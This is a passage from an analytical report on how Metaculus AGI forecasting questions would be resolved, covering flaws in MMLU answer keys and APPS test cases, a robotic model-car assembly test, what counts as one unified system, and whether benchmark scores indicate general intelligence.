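The effect can be much larger in a single subject. Of 100 virology questions, 33 had wrong keys and 24 had other faults. A perfect solver would lose the 33, so it would score 67% if it matched the key on all 24 of the others and 55% if it matched on half. Real models scored close to this. Gema and colleagues list ten leading models of the time, which scored from 55% to 60% on virology as a whole but from 86% to 93% on the questions without faults.

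The strong question used to require at least 75% in every subject, a condition that Metaculus later removed. A perfect solver would almost certainly have failed it on virology. MMLU has 166 virology questions, so 42 wrong keys would bring a perfect solver below 75%. The experts found 33 wrong keys among the 100 questions they checked, and at the same rate the other 66 would contain about 22 more. In college chemistry, 21 of the 100 questions have wrong keys and four have other faults. A perfect solver that got no credit for those four would score exactly 75%, so one mistake would make it fail.

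The experts could also be mistaken. When three of them checked the same virology questions, their agreement was 0.67, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. But the ceiling in the sample would rise to 75% only if eight of the 33 supposedly wrong answer keys were right.

In practice, a system had to give the official wrong answers to get 75% in virology, and it would be most likely to do this if it had memorized them. Some models show signs of having memorized parts of MMLU. In professional law and formal logic, Gema and colleagues found cases where models matched the key at least as often on faulty questions as on sound ones. The old minimum could therefore have disqualified a system that knew virology and admitted one that had memorized the key. Under the present rule, the errors in the virology key lower the mean over tasks by only about 0.6 points.

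### How APPS marks a program

For *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) took 10,000 problems from websites where programmers practise and compete, half for training and half for testing. Each problem describes a task in ordinary language, averaging about 300 words, and the system has to write a Python program that does it. Many different programs can be correct, so APPS has no answer key like MMLU's.

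The test half has three levels of difficulty. Most programmers with a year or two of experience could solve the 1,000 introductory problems, such as counting the vowels in a piece of text. The strong question uses the 3,000 interview-level problems, which resemble the questions in a technical job interview and often need a cleverly chosen method or data structure. The remaining 1,000 are as difficult as the problems in the hardest school and university programming contests.

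The benchmark's software marks a program by running it on a series of inputs and comparing each output with the expected one. The problem description usually includes a few of these test cases as examples, and the rest are hidden from the system. Problems in the test half have 21 cases on average.

"Strict accuracy" is the share of problems for which the program passes every case. A program that passes 20 of 21 cases gets no credit for that problem. Hendrycks and colleagues also reported the average share of cases passed, because strict scores in 2021 were so low that they hardly distinguished one model from another. The strong question uses strict accuracy, so a system has to pass every case on at least 2,700 of the 3,000 interview-level problems.

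### One answer or the best of many

The strong question counts only "top-1" accuracy, which allows one program per problem. Under top-k accuracy, a system submits k programs and gets the point if any of them passes. A system with a 50% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in five, so a mediocre system can get an excellent top-5 score. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) reports that Codex, an early OpenAI model for programming, solved 0.14% of the interview-level problems with one attempt and 3.70% with 1,000.

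In an intermediate case, the Codex researchers had the model write 1,000 programs for each problem, discarded those that failed the three examples in the problem description, and submitted one of the rest. This method scored 2.64%. A resolver could object that the criteria rule out generating many outputs and selecting the best. But the selection used only information that a human candidate would have, and the submitted program could still fail the hidden cases.

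In August 2022 Metaculus opened a group of questions about the best top-1 scores on the introductory problems, and it seems to have taken the stricter view. One of them resolved at 7.08. Codex had already reached 22.78% on these problems by filtering its drafts, so the resolver evidently did not count that method.

The stricter view is awkward today because coding systems routinely run and debug their programs before submitting them. A system that does this by itself and submits one final program should probably count as top-1. It should not count if someone uses the hidden test cases to choose among its programs.

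### The published interview-level scores

The scores below come from the APPS and Codex papers, DeepMind's *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), and the survey *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025). CodeChain is a method in which a model revises its programs over several rounds.

| System | Year | Programs submitted per problem | Interview-level score |
|---|---|---|---|
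| GPT-3 | 2021 | One | 0.03% |
| GPT-2, largest version tested | 2021 | One | 0.70% |
| Codex | 2021 | One | 0.14% |
| Codex | 2021 | One, from 1,000 filtered drafts | 2.64% |
| AlphaCode, small version | 2022 | Five, from 50,000 filtered drafts | 9.66% |
| GPT-3.5 with CodeChain | 2023 | One, after revision | 28.1% |
| GPT-4 with CodeChain | 2023 | One, after revision | 55.0% |

The last score needs some caution because the survey's results for GPT-4 with CodeChain on APPS are inconsistent. The overall score is 61.5%, but the scores for the three levels average only 51.9% when weighted by the number of problems. The overall score and the level scores probably come from different selections of problems.

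Anthropic reported a higher overall score, 70.2% for Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, but did not give separate scores for each difficulty level. The model still almost certainly fell short of the required interview-level score. If Anthropic used all 5,000 test problems, the model solved 3,510. If it also did at least as well on introductory problems as on interview-level ones, its interview-level score was at most about 88%. It would have reached that score only if it solved no competition problems and its 3,510 successes were spread evenly over the other 4,000 problems. If it solved every introductory problem and did equally well on the two harder levels, its interview-level score was about 63%. The true score was probably between the two.

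### Programs that pass when they should fail

A limited set of test cases can miss a bug. Some APPS problems have only two cases, and some accept only "yes" or "no" as an answer, so a program can pass by luck. A model called GPT-Neo apparently solved 12 of the two-case problems, but when Hendrycks and colleagues checked its programs by hand, eight were wrong. They put the rate of false passes below 1% because they divided the eight by nearly 900 two-case problems, most of which the model had failed. That is a fair estimate of how much luck added to GPT-Neo's score, but it is little help in judging whether a program that passes is correct.

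The AlphaCode paper examined 50 programs that had passed all the APPS cases and found that 60% were wrong. Another 10% were correct but too slow. These rates are much higher than one would expect from a good system under top-1 rules, because a weak model had 10,000 attempts at each problem and so could pass by luck more often.

Stronger models also benefit when problems have too few test cases, though probably much less. *OJBench* (2025), a benchmark of contest problems, reports that every model tested, including OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored lower as the researchers added test cases.

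### Correct programs that fail

For the strong question, tests that reject correct programs could matter more than tests that accept incorrect ones, because they could make the 90% pass mark unreachable. If more than 300 of the 3,000 interview-level problems have this fault, even a perfect programmer could score below 90%.

Hendrycks and colleagues assumed that the tests never reject a correct program, because the test cases come from websites whose many users would have noticed. Evidence from CodeContests, a similar benchmark that DeepMind built for AlphaCode, makes this doubtful. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) ran known correct programs on 122 CodeContests problems, and on 35 of them at least one of these programs failed. This was partly because some problems have several valid answers but the test accepts only one. If a problem asks for any route through a maze, for example, a program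 can find a valid route and still fail because the stored answer is a different one.

The share of broken APPS problems may differ from 29%, because CodeContests has different test cases and a problem's tests may reject one correct program but accept many others. But APPS took its problems from the same kind of website as CodeContests, and even a much lower rate would cause trouble.

The time limit also affects the score. The Codex researchers stopped any program that took more than three seconds on a test case. With 1,000 attempts, Codex solved 3.70% of the interview-level problems under this limit, and 7.94% when correct programs that exceeded it were counted. A limit is reasonable because contests also reject slow programs, but the strong question doesn't set one. Whoever runs the test should publish the limit with the result.

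### Abandoned before anyone passed

Laboratories usually stop reporting a benchmark at saturation, when the leading models all score near the top, but Anthropic dropped APPS earlier. It reported a score of 70.2% for its best model in March 2024, then left APPS out of the Claude 3.5 Sonnet results that June. It kept another coding test, HumanEval, on which the new model scored 92.0%. Anthropic gave no reason for dropping APPS, though the benchmark's unreliable test cases would have justified the decision.

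Since then, models have become much better at programming, but developers have had less and less reason to run APPS. A score of 95% on problems from 2021 wouldn't be impressive in 2026, and customers care more about whether a model can work on a large existing program. As a result, the only models with reported scores are ones that weren't good enough to pass, even though newer models probably would.

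The same gap has affected the Metaculus questions on introductory problems. The group closed to forecasts in September 2025 and was due to resolve by the end of that year, but it had still not resolved in June 2026. Forecasters had expected a score of 91.6%, according to a listing on Metaculus' *When will an AI be able to solve over 80% of competition-level* (2021). They may well have been right about what the best models could do, but their forecasts can't be scored until somebody produces a result.

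Researchers outside the big laboratories still use APPS. *ARIADNE* (2026), a paper on a method for writing contest programs, uses it as one of four benchmarks. A qualifying score could therefore still appear in an academic paper, though a paper about a new method may not test the strongest models or report the interview level separately.

### What a resolver could accept instead

The most direct solution is for someone outside the laboratories to run the test, which is possible because the problems are public. There are 3,000 problems, so a system with a true accuracy of 90% would usually score within about 1.1 percentage points of that. A score of 93% or more under published settings would be good evidence that the system had met this component.

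As with the old SAT papers, the main objection would be that the system might have memorized the answers, since the problems and many human solutions have been online for years. A resolver could check for memorization by also testing the system on LiveCodeBench, which keeps adding new contest problems.

A score just below 90% would be harder to interpret, because either the system or the tests could be at fault. At 87%, there would be 390 failures to examine. The resolver could check those problems by running programs that the original websites had accepted. If those programs failed too, the test cases would be at fault. Leaving out the problems with faulty tests would be fair to the system but would change the published benchmark, so the resolver should report the score both with and without them.

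The other option is to accept a result on a harder benchmark. If a system solves nearly all of a set of new contest problems, it would be strange to keep the question open because nobody had tested the system on easier ones. A system is also less likely to have memorized new problems, and some newer benchmarks check programs more thoroughly. In the AlphaCode researchers' sample, for instance, only 4% of the programs that passed CodeContests were wrong.

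The strong question accepts a "sufficiently similar" test or demonstration for both the Turing test and the model car, but has no such provision for APPS. It specifies the benchmark, the level and the measure, so Barnett probably did not intend to allow a substitute. There is also no rule for converting scores on other benchmarks into APPS scores. A system that solves 70% of a harder set might solve 95% of the interview-level problems in APPS, or only 85%. Tests based on large software projects are even less comparable, since they mostly measure whether a system can navigate other people's code.

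*Proving the Coding Interview* (2025) offers a substitute that is closer to the original. It turns APPS problems into formal statements in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The system has to write a program and prove that it has the stated properties, so it can't pass by luck on a few test cases. If a system did this for 90% of the interview-level problems, it would be hard to argue that it couldn't program at that level. Failure would be much weaker evidence that it couldn't, because many good programmers cannot write formal proofs.

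An outside run on APPS itself is the best of these options because it applies the test that forecasters agreed to. Results on harder benchmarks are more useful for deciding which system is worth testing.

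## Checking the robotic assembly test

The last of the strong question's four components is the only test in either bundle that requires a robot. The robot has to build a large model of a 1979 Formula One Ferrari by itself, following instructions written for people. Researchers have measured how well robots assemble furniture and toy bricks, but those builds took fewer than ten steps, while the Ferrari takes hundreds.

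### What building the Ferrari involves

The kit is older than the "circa-2021" date given in the criteria. According to Scalemates' *Ferrari 312 T4 F1 1979*, an entry in a database for model builders, De Agostini released it in 2014 as a partwork, a kit sold in instalments. *1979 Ferrari 312 T4*, a product page from Agora Models, which sold the kit later, lists about 450 metal and plastic parts. The finished car is 55 cm long and weighs 2.65 kg.

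The instructions have at least 105 stages, judging by Agora Models' *Ferrari 312 T4 Pack 12*. The first 15 stages contain 112 numbered steps, so the whole build probably has around 800, although some are optional and others only involve checking the result. Agora Models doesn't give a building time, but if each stage took 20 to 30 minutes, a person would need roughly 35 to 50 hours, plus time for glue and decals to dry.

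The first stage in Centauria's *Build the Ferrari* (2014) is the front spoiler. The builder soaks each thin printed decal in warm water for about 30 seconds, slides it into place with tweezers and adjusts it with a cotton bud. The decals then need several hours to dry. Plastic glue does not stick to chrome, so the builder has to scrape the chrome off the joints without damaging the decals.

The engine is harder. Agora Models' *Ferrari 312 T4 Pack 02* lists 16 types of screw, the smallest 1.7 mm thick and 3 mm long. Types J and N have the same size, head and colour, and differ only in their thread, because one is for plastic and the other for metal. The builder also connects 12 flexible spark plug leads, each of which has to pass in front of the air intakes and under a flange. Much later, in *Ferrari 312 T4 Pack 11*, the builder tidies cables and tubes inside the cockpit with tweezers and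 double-sided tape.

A robot therefore has to match photographs to real parts and handle objects that are tiny, sticky or floppy. It also has to notice when something has gone wrong, because a robot that only replayed recorded movements would soon get stuck. Some pins do not fit until the builder files the hole wider, and a wheel will not turn unless the builder tightens its screw fully and then loosens it half a turn.

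Because the build is so long, a robot must be able to recover from mistakes. If any failed step ruined the model, a robot that succeeded at 99% of steps would finish 800 steps only about once in 3,100 attempts. To have an even chance of finishing, it would need to succeed at about 99.9% of steps. But a builder can undo most mistakes, so a less accurate robot could still finish if it reliably noticed and corrected its errors.

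### What robots have built so far

Many recent robots run on a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. In *FurnitureVLA*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) used one to assemble a full-size IKEA chair with two robot arms. They further trained π0.5, a general model from the company Physical Intelligence, on 100 recordings of a person building the same chair by remote control.

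Without the extra training, π0.5 never completed any of the three pieces of furniture that the researchers tried in simulation. (Physical Intelligence has since released a newer model, π0.7, which the researchers did not test.) The real robot sometimes corrected itself, for example by letting go of a badly held seat and gripping it again. The researchers think it learned this from the person in the recordings, who had made similar corrections. They replaced the chair's screws with magnets, which pulled the parts together even when the robot was a centimetre off, a much larger error than a screw 1.7 mm thick would allow.

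Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) came closer to a general method in *BrickCraft-Duo*. They taught two robot arms to attach single Duplo bricks (large LEGO bricks for young children), then used software to combine these skills to build five different structures. The robots did well on four-step builds but succeeded in only one of 15 attempts at builds of eight or nine steps. People then corrected the robots' mistakes by remote control, and the researchers retrained the skills on those corrections. After the retraining, the robots completed 11 of 15.

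That is good progress, but it implies a success rate of about 96% or 97% per brick. A robot that failed this often and could not recover would complete fewer than 30 steps on average, and the first three stages of the Ferrari have 33. The robots also worked from a digital design, so they did not have to read a manual.

*JARVIS* (2026) tests exactly that ability. An AI model receives a picture-only LEGO manual and writes programs to control a simulated robot arm. The researchers gave partial credit for bricks near the right place, yet the best of nine models averaged only 17.4 points out of 100. For three leading models starting from small structures, the average score fell from 40 on tasks with one or two bricks to 18 on tasks with three to five. The models were also poor at recovering from errors. When the researchers disturbed 25 builds, the models improved only eight of them.

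These scores probably understate what the best systems could do in December 2026, because the nine models included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 but none of the current leaders. Even so, forecasters seem to have expected faster progress. In late 2024, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will there be machine-kindergartner parity in LEGO construction?* was September 2026, a month before *JARVIS* appeared.

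Google DeepMind's latest robot model has the widest range of skills among these systems. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced it in November as the company's most capable vision-language-action model. DeepMind tested it on more than 200 tasks, including tying a bow on a gift box. Its reliability varied a lot. It closed a toolbox lid in 93% of attempts, took down a hanging cup in 75% and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%, according to the Chinese technology report *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (智东西, 2026). The previous version, from July, could control a whole humanoid robot, but *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* (Constantin, 2026) noted that its dexterity still lagged.

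The new model also had a 96% success rate on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, but the task was sorting rather than assembly. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the robot made or how long each one took.

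| Task | Length | Result | Training on the same task | Help or simplification | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IKEA chair | 7 subtasks, about 2.5 minutes | 6 of 15 complete | 100 recorded builds | Magnets instead of screws; parts laid out near set positions | Ma and colleagues |
| Short Duplo builds | 4 steps | 9 of 10 complete | Single-brick skills only | A person places the first brick | Yu and colleagues |
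| Longer Duplo builds | 8 or 9 steps | 11 of 15 complete | Human corrections during earlier attempts | A person places the first brick | Yu and colleagues |
| LEGO from picture manuals | 1 to 29 bricks | Best average score 17.4 out of 100 | None | Simulation, with ready-made gripping and placing skills | *JARVIS* |
| Sorting car parts | Not disclosed | 96% success | Not disclosed | No assembly | 凤凰网 |

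None of these systems would meet the component. The physical builds were short and did not start from a printed manual, and the one test that used manuals was in simulation. None of the builds involved glue, small screws or flexible cables, and people laid out the parts or placed the first brick for the robots that built real objects.

### What would count as equivalent

The criteria accept "the equivalent of" the Ferrari kit or a "sufficiently similar demonstration", but define neither phrase. Some flexibility is useful because the kit is hard to get. Agora Models offers its edition of 60 only to members of its customer club, so a laboratory might have to buy an old kit from a collector.

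Another large model kit with several hundred parts, small screws, glue, cables and a printed manual would clearly be equivalent. An IKEA chair would not be, even though it uses real screws, because it has far fewer and much larger parts. A 500-brick LEGO set is a closer case. It would test whether a robot could follow a long manual, but the bricks all join in much the same way and need no tools, so a strict resolver should probably reject it. Assembling a complicated gearbox could count if the robot worked from written instructions rather than a program written for that gearbox.

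Practice is likely to cause more disagreement. The criteria don't prevent a developer from training a robot on the same kit, and a person who had already built the car twice could still follow the manual. But the component requires "general robotic capabilities", and the car is an example of what such capabilities make possible. A robot that had learned from 100 recorded builds of this Ferrari might be unable to build anything else. The best check would be to give the robot a second kit that it hadn't been trained on. If it built that one too, practice on the first would hardly matter.

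The resolver would also have to decide how much help is acceptable. The phrase "appropriate actuators" lets the developer choose the robot's arms, hands and tools, since the component is mainly a test of the software that controls them. "Autonomously" rules out a remote operator and anyone who steps in to straighten a crooked part. Opening the packets and putting the parts on a table seems acceptable. Turning each part to face the gripper would be too much help, because finding and orienting parts is a large share of the work. Converting the manual into a digital plan for the robot would also be too much.

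The result only has to be satisfactory, which is fairly easy to judge because each stage in the guides ends with a photograph of the finished work. According to Agora Models, the completed car also has working suspension and removable bodywork, so a resolver could check that the wheels turn, the suspension moves and the panels come off. The optional painting that makes parts look worn should not matter.

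The test has no time limit, so a robot that took three weeks could pass. As with the two-hour Turing test, one success is enough, however many failures came before it. In an 800-step build, a robot that had a 99.7% chance of completing each step and couldn't recover from errors would finish about one build in eleven. A resolver should therefore ask for the number of earlier attempts as well as a continuous video of the successful build.

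### Should general intelligence include manual skill?

Some people think AGI should be able to do physical work, and others think this requirement confuses intelligence with manual dexterity. The LEAP panel's definition covers only non-physical work, while the one in OpenAI's charter could include a great deal of manual labour.

The argument for a physical test is that many people can do physical work that requires judgment. Much of the judgment that cooks, nurses and electricians use concerns objects that do not behave as expected. A system that could explain how to repair a boiler but not repair one would lack an ability that many people have. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad made a related argument around 1990, when he proposed a "Total Turing Test" in which a machine would also have to handle objects as a person does. He thought that words get their meaning partly from our ability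 to recognize and deal with the things they refer to, so a machine that had only processed text might not understand them.

On the other hand, a person paralysed from the neck down does not become less intelligent. The strong question partly allows for this by letting the developer supply any suitable robot body, but controlling that body is still a separate skill. A robot might also fail because its fingers have no sense of touch, which would be little evidence about its ability to reason.

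The most practical objection is that an AI could have large effects without a body. A system that did all desk work as well as people would change science, software, law and finance, and it could direct human workers to do any physical work it needed. Governments and companies would want to know about that system well before it could build a model car, so a forecast that requires passing the robotic test could give them a dangerously late date.

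The length of the delay depends on whether a system with that much ability could quickly solve robotics. If it could design better robots and train them in simulation, the car might follow within months, and including it would do the forecast little harm. But robots also need hardware and experience of the physical world, and both take time to produce. Ma and colleagues needed a person to assemble a chair 100 times by remote control to reach a 40% success rate. If each new kind of work required something similar, the delay could be many years.

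The objection is convincing if the forecast is meant to warn about AI's effects on science or office work. The physical test makes more sense in a forecast of when machines could take over human work in general. Even then, assembling one model car is a narrow sample of that work, since it involves no walking, heavy lifting or contact with other people.

### If the car is the last test

Suppose a system passes the conversation, knowledge and coding tests in 2027, and a later one passes all four in 2033. The strong question would resolve to 2033, because the last test to be passed determines the date. From 2027 onwards, its forecast would in effect be about robotics, even though its headline would still be about a "general AI system". The system that built the car would also need to pass the other three tests, which could be a problem if a language model were directing a separate robot controller.

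In June 2026 the median date on a smaller Metaculus question, *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer*, was 13 August 2030, four months after the strong question's December median. The two medians look inconsistent, because a personal computer has far fewer parts than the Ferrari and the strong question also requires three other tests.

Part of the explanation may be that the computer question requires robots that people can buy, while a single laboratory demonstration is enough for the car. Only 19 people had forecast on the computer question, and they had done so half a year earlier. But some forecasters on the strong question may be thinking mainly about language models, or expecting a resolver to accept something much easier than the Ferrari as its equivalent. If so, the strong question's median is too early for the test as written.

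## Checking that one system did it all, and what that would show

Mollick credited GPT-3 with passing one of the weak question's tests and GPT-4 with passing another. Even if every entry in his tally had been right, the question could not have resolved, because both Metaculus questions require one system to pass every test. A resolver therefore has to decide what counts as one system. If a single system does pass, people will still disagree about whether it has general intelligence or is only good at four tests.

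### What "unified" rules out

The criteria require a "unified" system. According to the explanation in Manifold's copy of the strong question, this should be "a single system applicable to many problems" and must not be "cobbled together as a set of sub-systems" that each specialise in one kind of test.

The criteria's example of enough integration is a system that can explain its answers or report its progress. This is a weak check today because someone could connect a chatbot to a program that only plays *Montezuma's Revenge*, and the chatbot could describe the screen while the other program played. The criteria also state that they don't really require introspection, so the description wouldn't have to reflect how the program chose its moves. A resolver should give more weight to the stated purpose than to the example, but would still need to use a good deal of judgment. One trader on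 *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* called unification "somewhat subjective".

If a language model uses a chess engine whenever a user wants a game, a resolver could ignore the engine, because neither bundle includes chess and the engine wouldn't help the model pass anything. But the clause is meant to exclude a model that hands *Montezuma's Revenge* to an agent trained only on that game. A language model that directs a separate robot controller falls in between. The pair could reasonably count as one system if the controller can do many kinds of physical task, but it should fail if the controller can build only that Ferrari.

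Some AI products consist of several models and a router, which decides which model should answer each request. OpenAI described GPT-5 as a "unified system" on its release in 2025, although a router in ChatGPT chose between a fast model and a slower one that reasoned for longer. Both were general models, so the description seems fair. It would not fit a product whose router sent pronoun questions to UNICORN and exam pages to a mathematics program. A resolver can often avoid the issue by switching off the router and giving every test to the same model, because the router doesn't matter if that model passes them all.

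A single network fine-tuned on all four tests is harder to judge. Nobody could divide it into sub-systems, because the same weights (the numbers a network learns in training) would handle the pronouns, the exam and the game. It could also discuss its answers. But it might be poor at everything else, and narrow fine-tuning can make a model worse at unrelated tasks.

The criteria do not forbid training for the tests. A strict resolver could still object that a network trained this way is not "applicable to many problems", and could check by giving it tasks outside the bundle. But the criteria set no pass mark for those tasks, so a developer who had met every written condition would have good grounds to complain.

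### How much the harness can matter

A language model needs a harness to play a game or operate a computer, so in those tests "the system" is always the model plus some other software. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by the non-profit ARC Prize, shows how much that software can matter. ARC-AGI-3 is ARC Prize's benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games, in which players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal.

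ARC Prize ran Astra with two main harnesses. In the standard one, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes for itself. The other, called the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so the model can reuse earlier work. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The table gives its scores at each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

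| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

If ARC-AGI-3 were a component with a 90% pass mark, Astra would fail at every setting with one harness and pass at every setting with the other.

ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should succeed with the standard harness, since the harness provides all the information needed to solve each game. That is a demanding condition, because a person playing a game doesn't have to rebuild their train of thought from notes between moves. The Provider Adapter adds no knowledge of the games and no special program for solving them, so a resolver should probably treat it as part of the system.

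In a third harness, PRO-LONG, Astra could also write and run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and moving patrols. ARC Prize describes these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had no such tools.

Astra's programs were specialised, but it wrote them itself after seeing the game. For a bundle, the most useful question is probably who supplied the specialised part. A route-finding program is evidence of the model's ability if the model writes it during the test, but not if an engineer wrote it for that maze.

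A resolver should also ask for the same harness on every component, as far as possible. Some differences are unavoidable, because a game needs controls that an exam doesn't. But if a developer built four harnesses, each with memory and planning software designed for one test, the result would be a set of specialised sub-systems around a shared model.

### The argument from four tests to general intelligence

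Bundles rest on the hope that several passes together are much better evidence of general intelligence than one. Neither Aguirre nor Barnett set out the reasoning in the criteria, but it presumably goes something like this:

1. The tests require very different abilities.
2. One system has passed them all.
3. Nobody built the system specifically for those tests.
4. In people, abilities like these tend to go together.
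5. The system will therefore probably do well on many tasks that nobody has tested.

The strength of this argument depends heavily on how different the tests are. Suppose a narrow system has a 30% chance of passing each of the four tests. If the results were independent, its chance of passing all four would be less than 1%, so a system that passed all four would probably not be narrow. But if every system that could pass one test could also pass the rest, the chance would still be 30%, and the other three tests would add no evidence.

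### Are the tests different enough?

Psychologists have long studied a similar problem in people. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single "general intelligence", or *g*, explained this. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between people's scores on different mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A general factor accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation in scores.

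Researchers have since applied the same methods to language models, treating the models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. Factor analysis is a way to find a few hidden quantities, called factors, that could explain why scores vary. If one factor explains most of the variation, the benchmarks rank the models in much the same order.

The table compares five of these studies. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes the earliest, by Burnell and colleagues. The other four are *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026), Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), and a study by Ilić and Gignac. The studies calculate the shares in somewhat different ways, so small differences between them mean little.

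| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Share explained by the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33%, with two other factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 74.5% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

In four of the five studies, one factor explains more of the variation than *g* does in people. This is evidence that abilities go together, and also evidence against the idea that the tests measure different things. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* concludes that many benchmarks measure the same underlying thing.

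Krakauer measures the overlap by dividing the variation in scores into independent directions. If λ is the amount of variation in each direction, the effective number of dimensions is (Σλ)² / Σλ². For five benchmarks, this would be 5 if the variation were spread evenly and 1 if it all lay in one direction. Krakauer got about 1.2, so his five benchmarks gave little more information for telling models apart than one would.

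The bundles may be more varied than the benchmarks in the five studies. Krakauer's five benchmarks are all written tests of knowledge, mathematics or programming, and Zhu left the only benchmark with images out of the main analysis because too few models had scores on it. None of the studies includes a robot, an Atari game or a Turing test. These components probably provide most of a bundle's variety, but nobody has measured how closely success on them correlates with success on exams.

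Even some written tests overlap less than the totals suggest. Among the eight benchmarks for which Krakauer had enough data, the weakest correlation was 0.42, between WinoGrande and a set of competition mathematics problems. These two benchmarks closely resemble the weak question's two written tests. The nearest equivalents for the strong question are HumanEval, the coding test, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Their correlation was only 0.04. Neither figure is reliable, because Krakauer accepted correlations based on as few as five models.

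Variety alone would not make four tests representative. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) criticises researchers for treating a few influential benchmarks as milestones on the way to general AI. Its title comes from a children's book in which Grover, the *Sesame Street* character, visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. After many rooms of oddly chosen objects, he finds a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. Adding tasks cannot make a benchmark general, just as adding rooms could not make the museum complete.

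Adding a fifth or sixth component would make a bundle harder to pass, but its tests would still be ones that somebody happened to choose. A pollster can learn about millions of voters from a random sample of a thousand. Tasks can't be sampled that way, because nobody has a list of all the tasks that people can do.

### Do the tests measure what they are supposed to?

A test has construct validity if its scores are good evidence of the ability it is meant to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

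One of their examples is relevant to the weak question's mathematics test, because part of the SAT from those years did not allow calculators. When an exam forbids calculators, its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on that exam is therefore a poor guide to how it would handle awkward numbers, which are common in real work.

Researchers disagree about what WinoGrande measures. Its designers wanted a test of common sense, while Ilić and Gignac class it as a test of reading. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) discusses it as a benchmark for general intelligence, but objects that nobody can infer general intelligence from a correct answer, because a system could have reached that answer in another way, such as by treating the task as merely sorting sentences into two classes.

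That objection is too strong if it means that correct answers are no evidence at all. A doctor can't be certain of a disease from one symptom, but several symptoms that rarely have another cause can make it very likely. The same is true of tests if there are few other ways to pass them. Language models solved the Winograd sentences in a way the test's designers had not expected, so the designers had clearly underestimated how many other ways there were.

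### Was the system built for the tests?

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, made the best-known argument against measuring intelligence by skill. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), he points out that people are not born knowing chess, so someone who plays it well must have learned it, and the ability that let them learn chess would let them learn many other things. But a chess program's skill can come entirely from its programmers, in which case the skill is evidence of their intelligence.

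According to Chollet, developers can make a system skilled at a task by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying enormous amounts of practice. In the extreme case, a program could store a table of situations with a good action for each, and respond to a new situation by looking up the most similar one. With enough data it could master almost any video game, but it would be no better prepared for a different one.

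OpenAI Five, a program for the team game *Dota 2*, is his main example of skill gained through sheer volume of training. It beat top human players after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play, but it could use only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of its public release, non-champion players had found ways to beat it reliably.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same amount of practice, the more intelligent one reaches a higher level on tasks that are new to it. The definition also considers the range of tasks and how much each differs from what the system has seen before. This makes intelligence a matter of degree within some range of tasks, so there is no single point at which a system becomes intelligent.

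By this standard, the bundles control for very little. Metaculus removed the weak question's limit on SAT papers, and that question's limit on hours of play means less for a model that has read walkthroughs. The strong question has no such limits. Chollet also criticises sets of tasks that developers know in advance, and both bundles have been public on Metaculus since 2020.

Some forecasting questions deal with this better. Manifold's *Chance off-the-shelf AI system can play as well as casual player* covers arbitrary family board games, and the system must start from the rules, without fine-tuning on the game it will play. A resolver who suspected that a system had been specially trained for a bundle could similarly try it on a different Atari game, though the result would not officially count.

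Ordinary commercial training is a greater risk than a developer training a model just to settle a Metaculus question, which is unlikely. Companies want good scores on exams and coding tests, so they train their models on large amounts of similar material. A model can therefore be well prepared for half of a bundle even if no one had the bundle in mind.

### Why do the scores rise together?

The factor studies found that models that do well on some tests in the set tend to do well on all of them, which resembles the pattern in people. This could have several causes. Krakauer distinguishes a shared mechanism, such as the network design that nearly all language models use, from shared training text and from the fact that later models are better than earlier ones.

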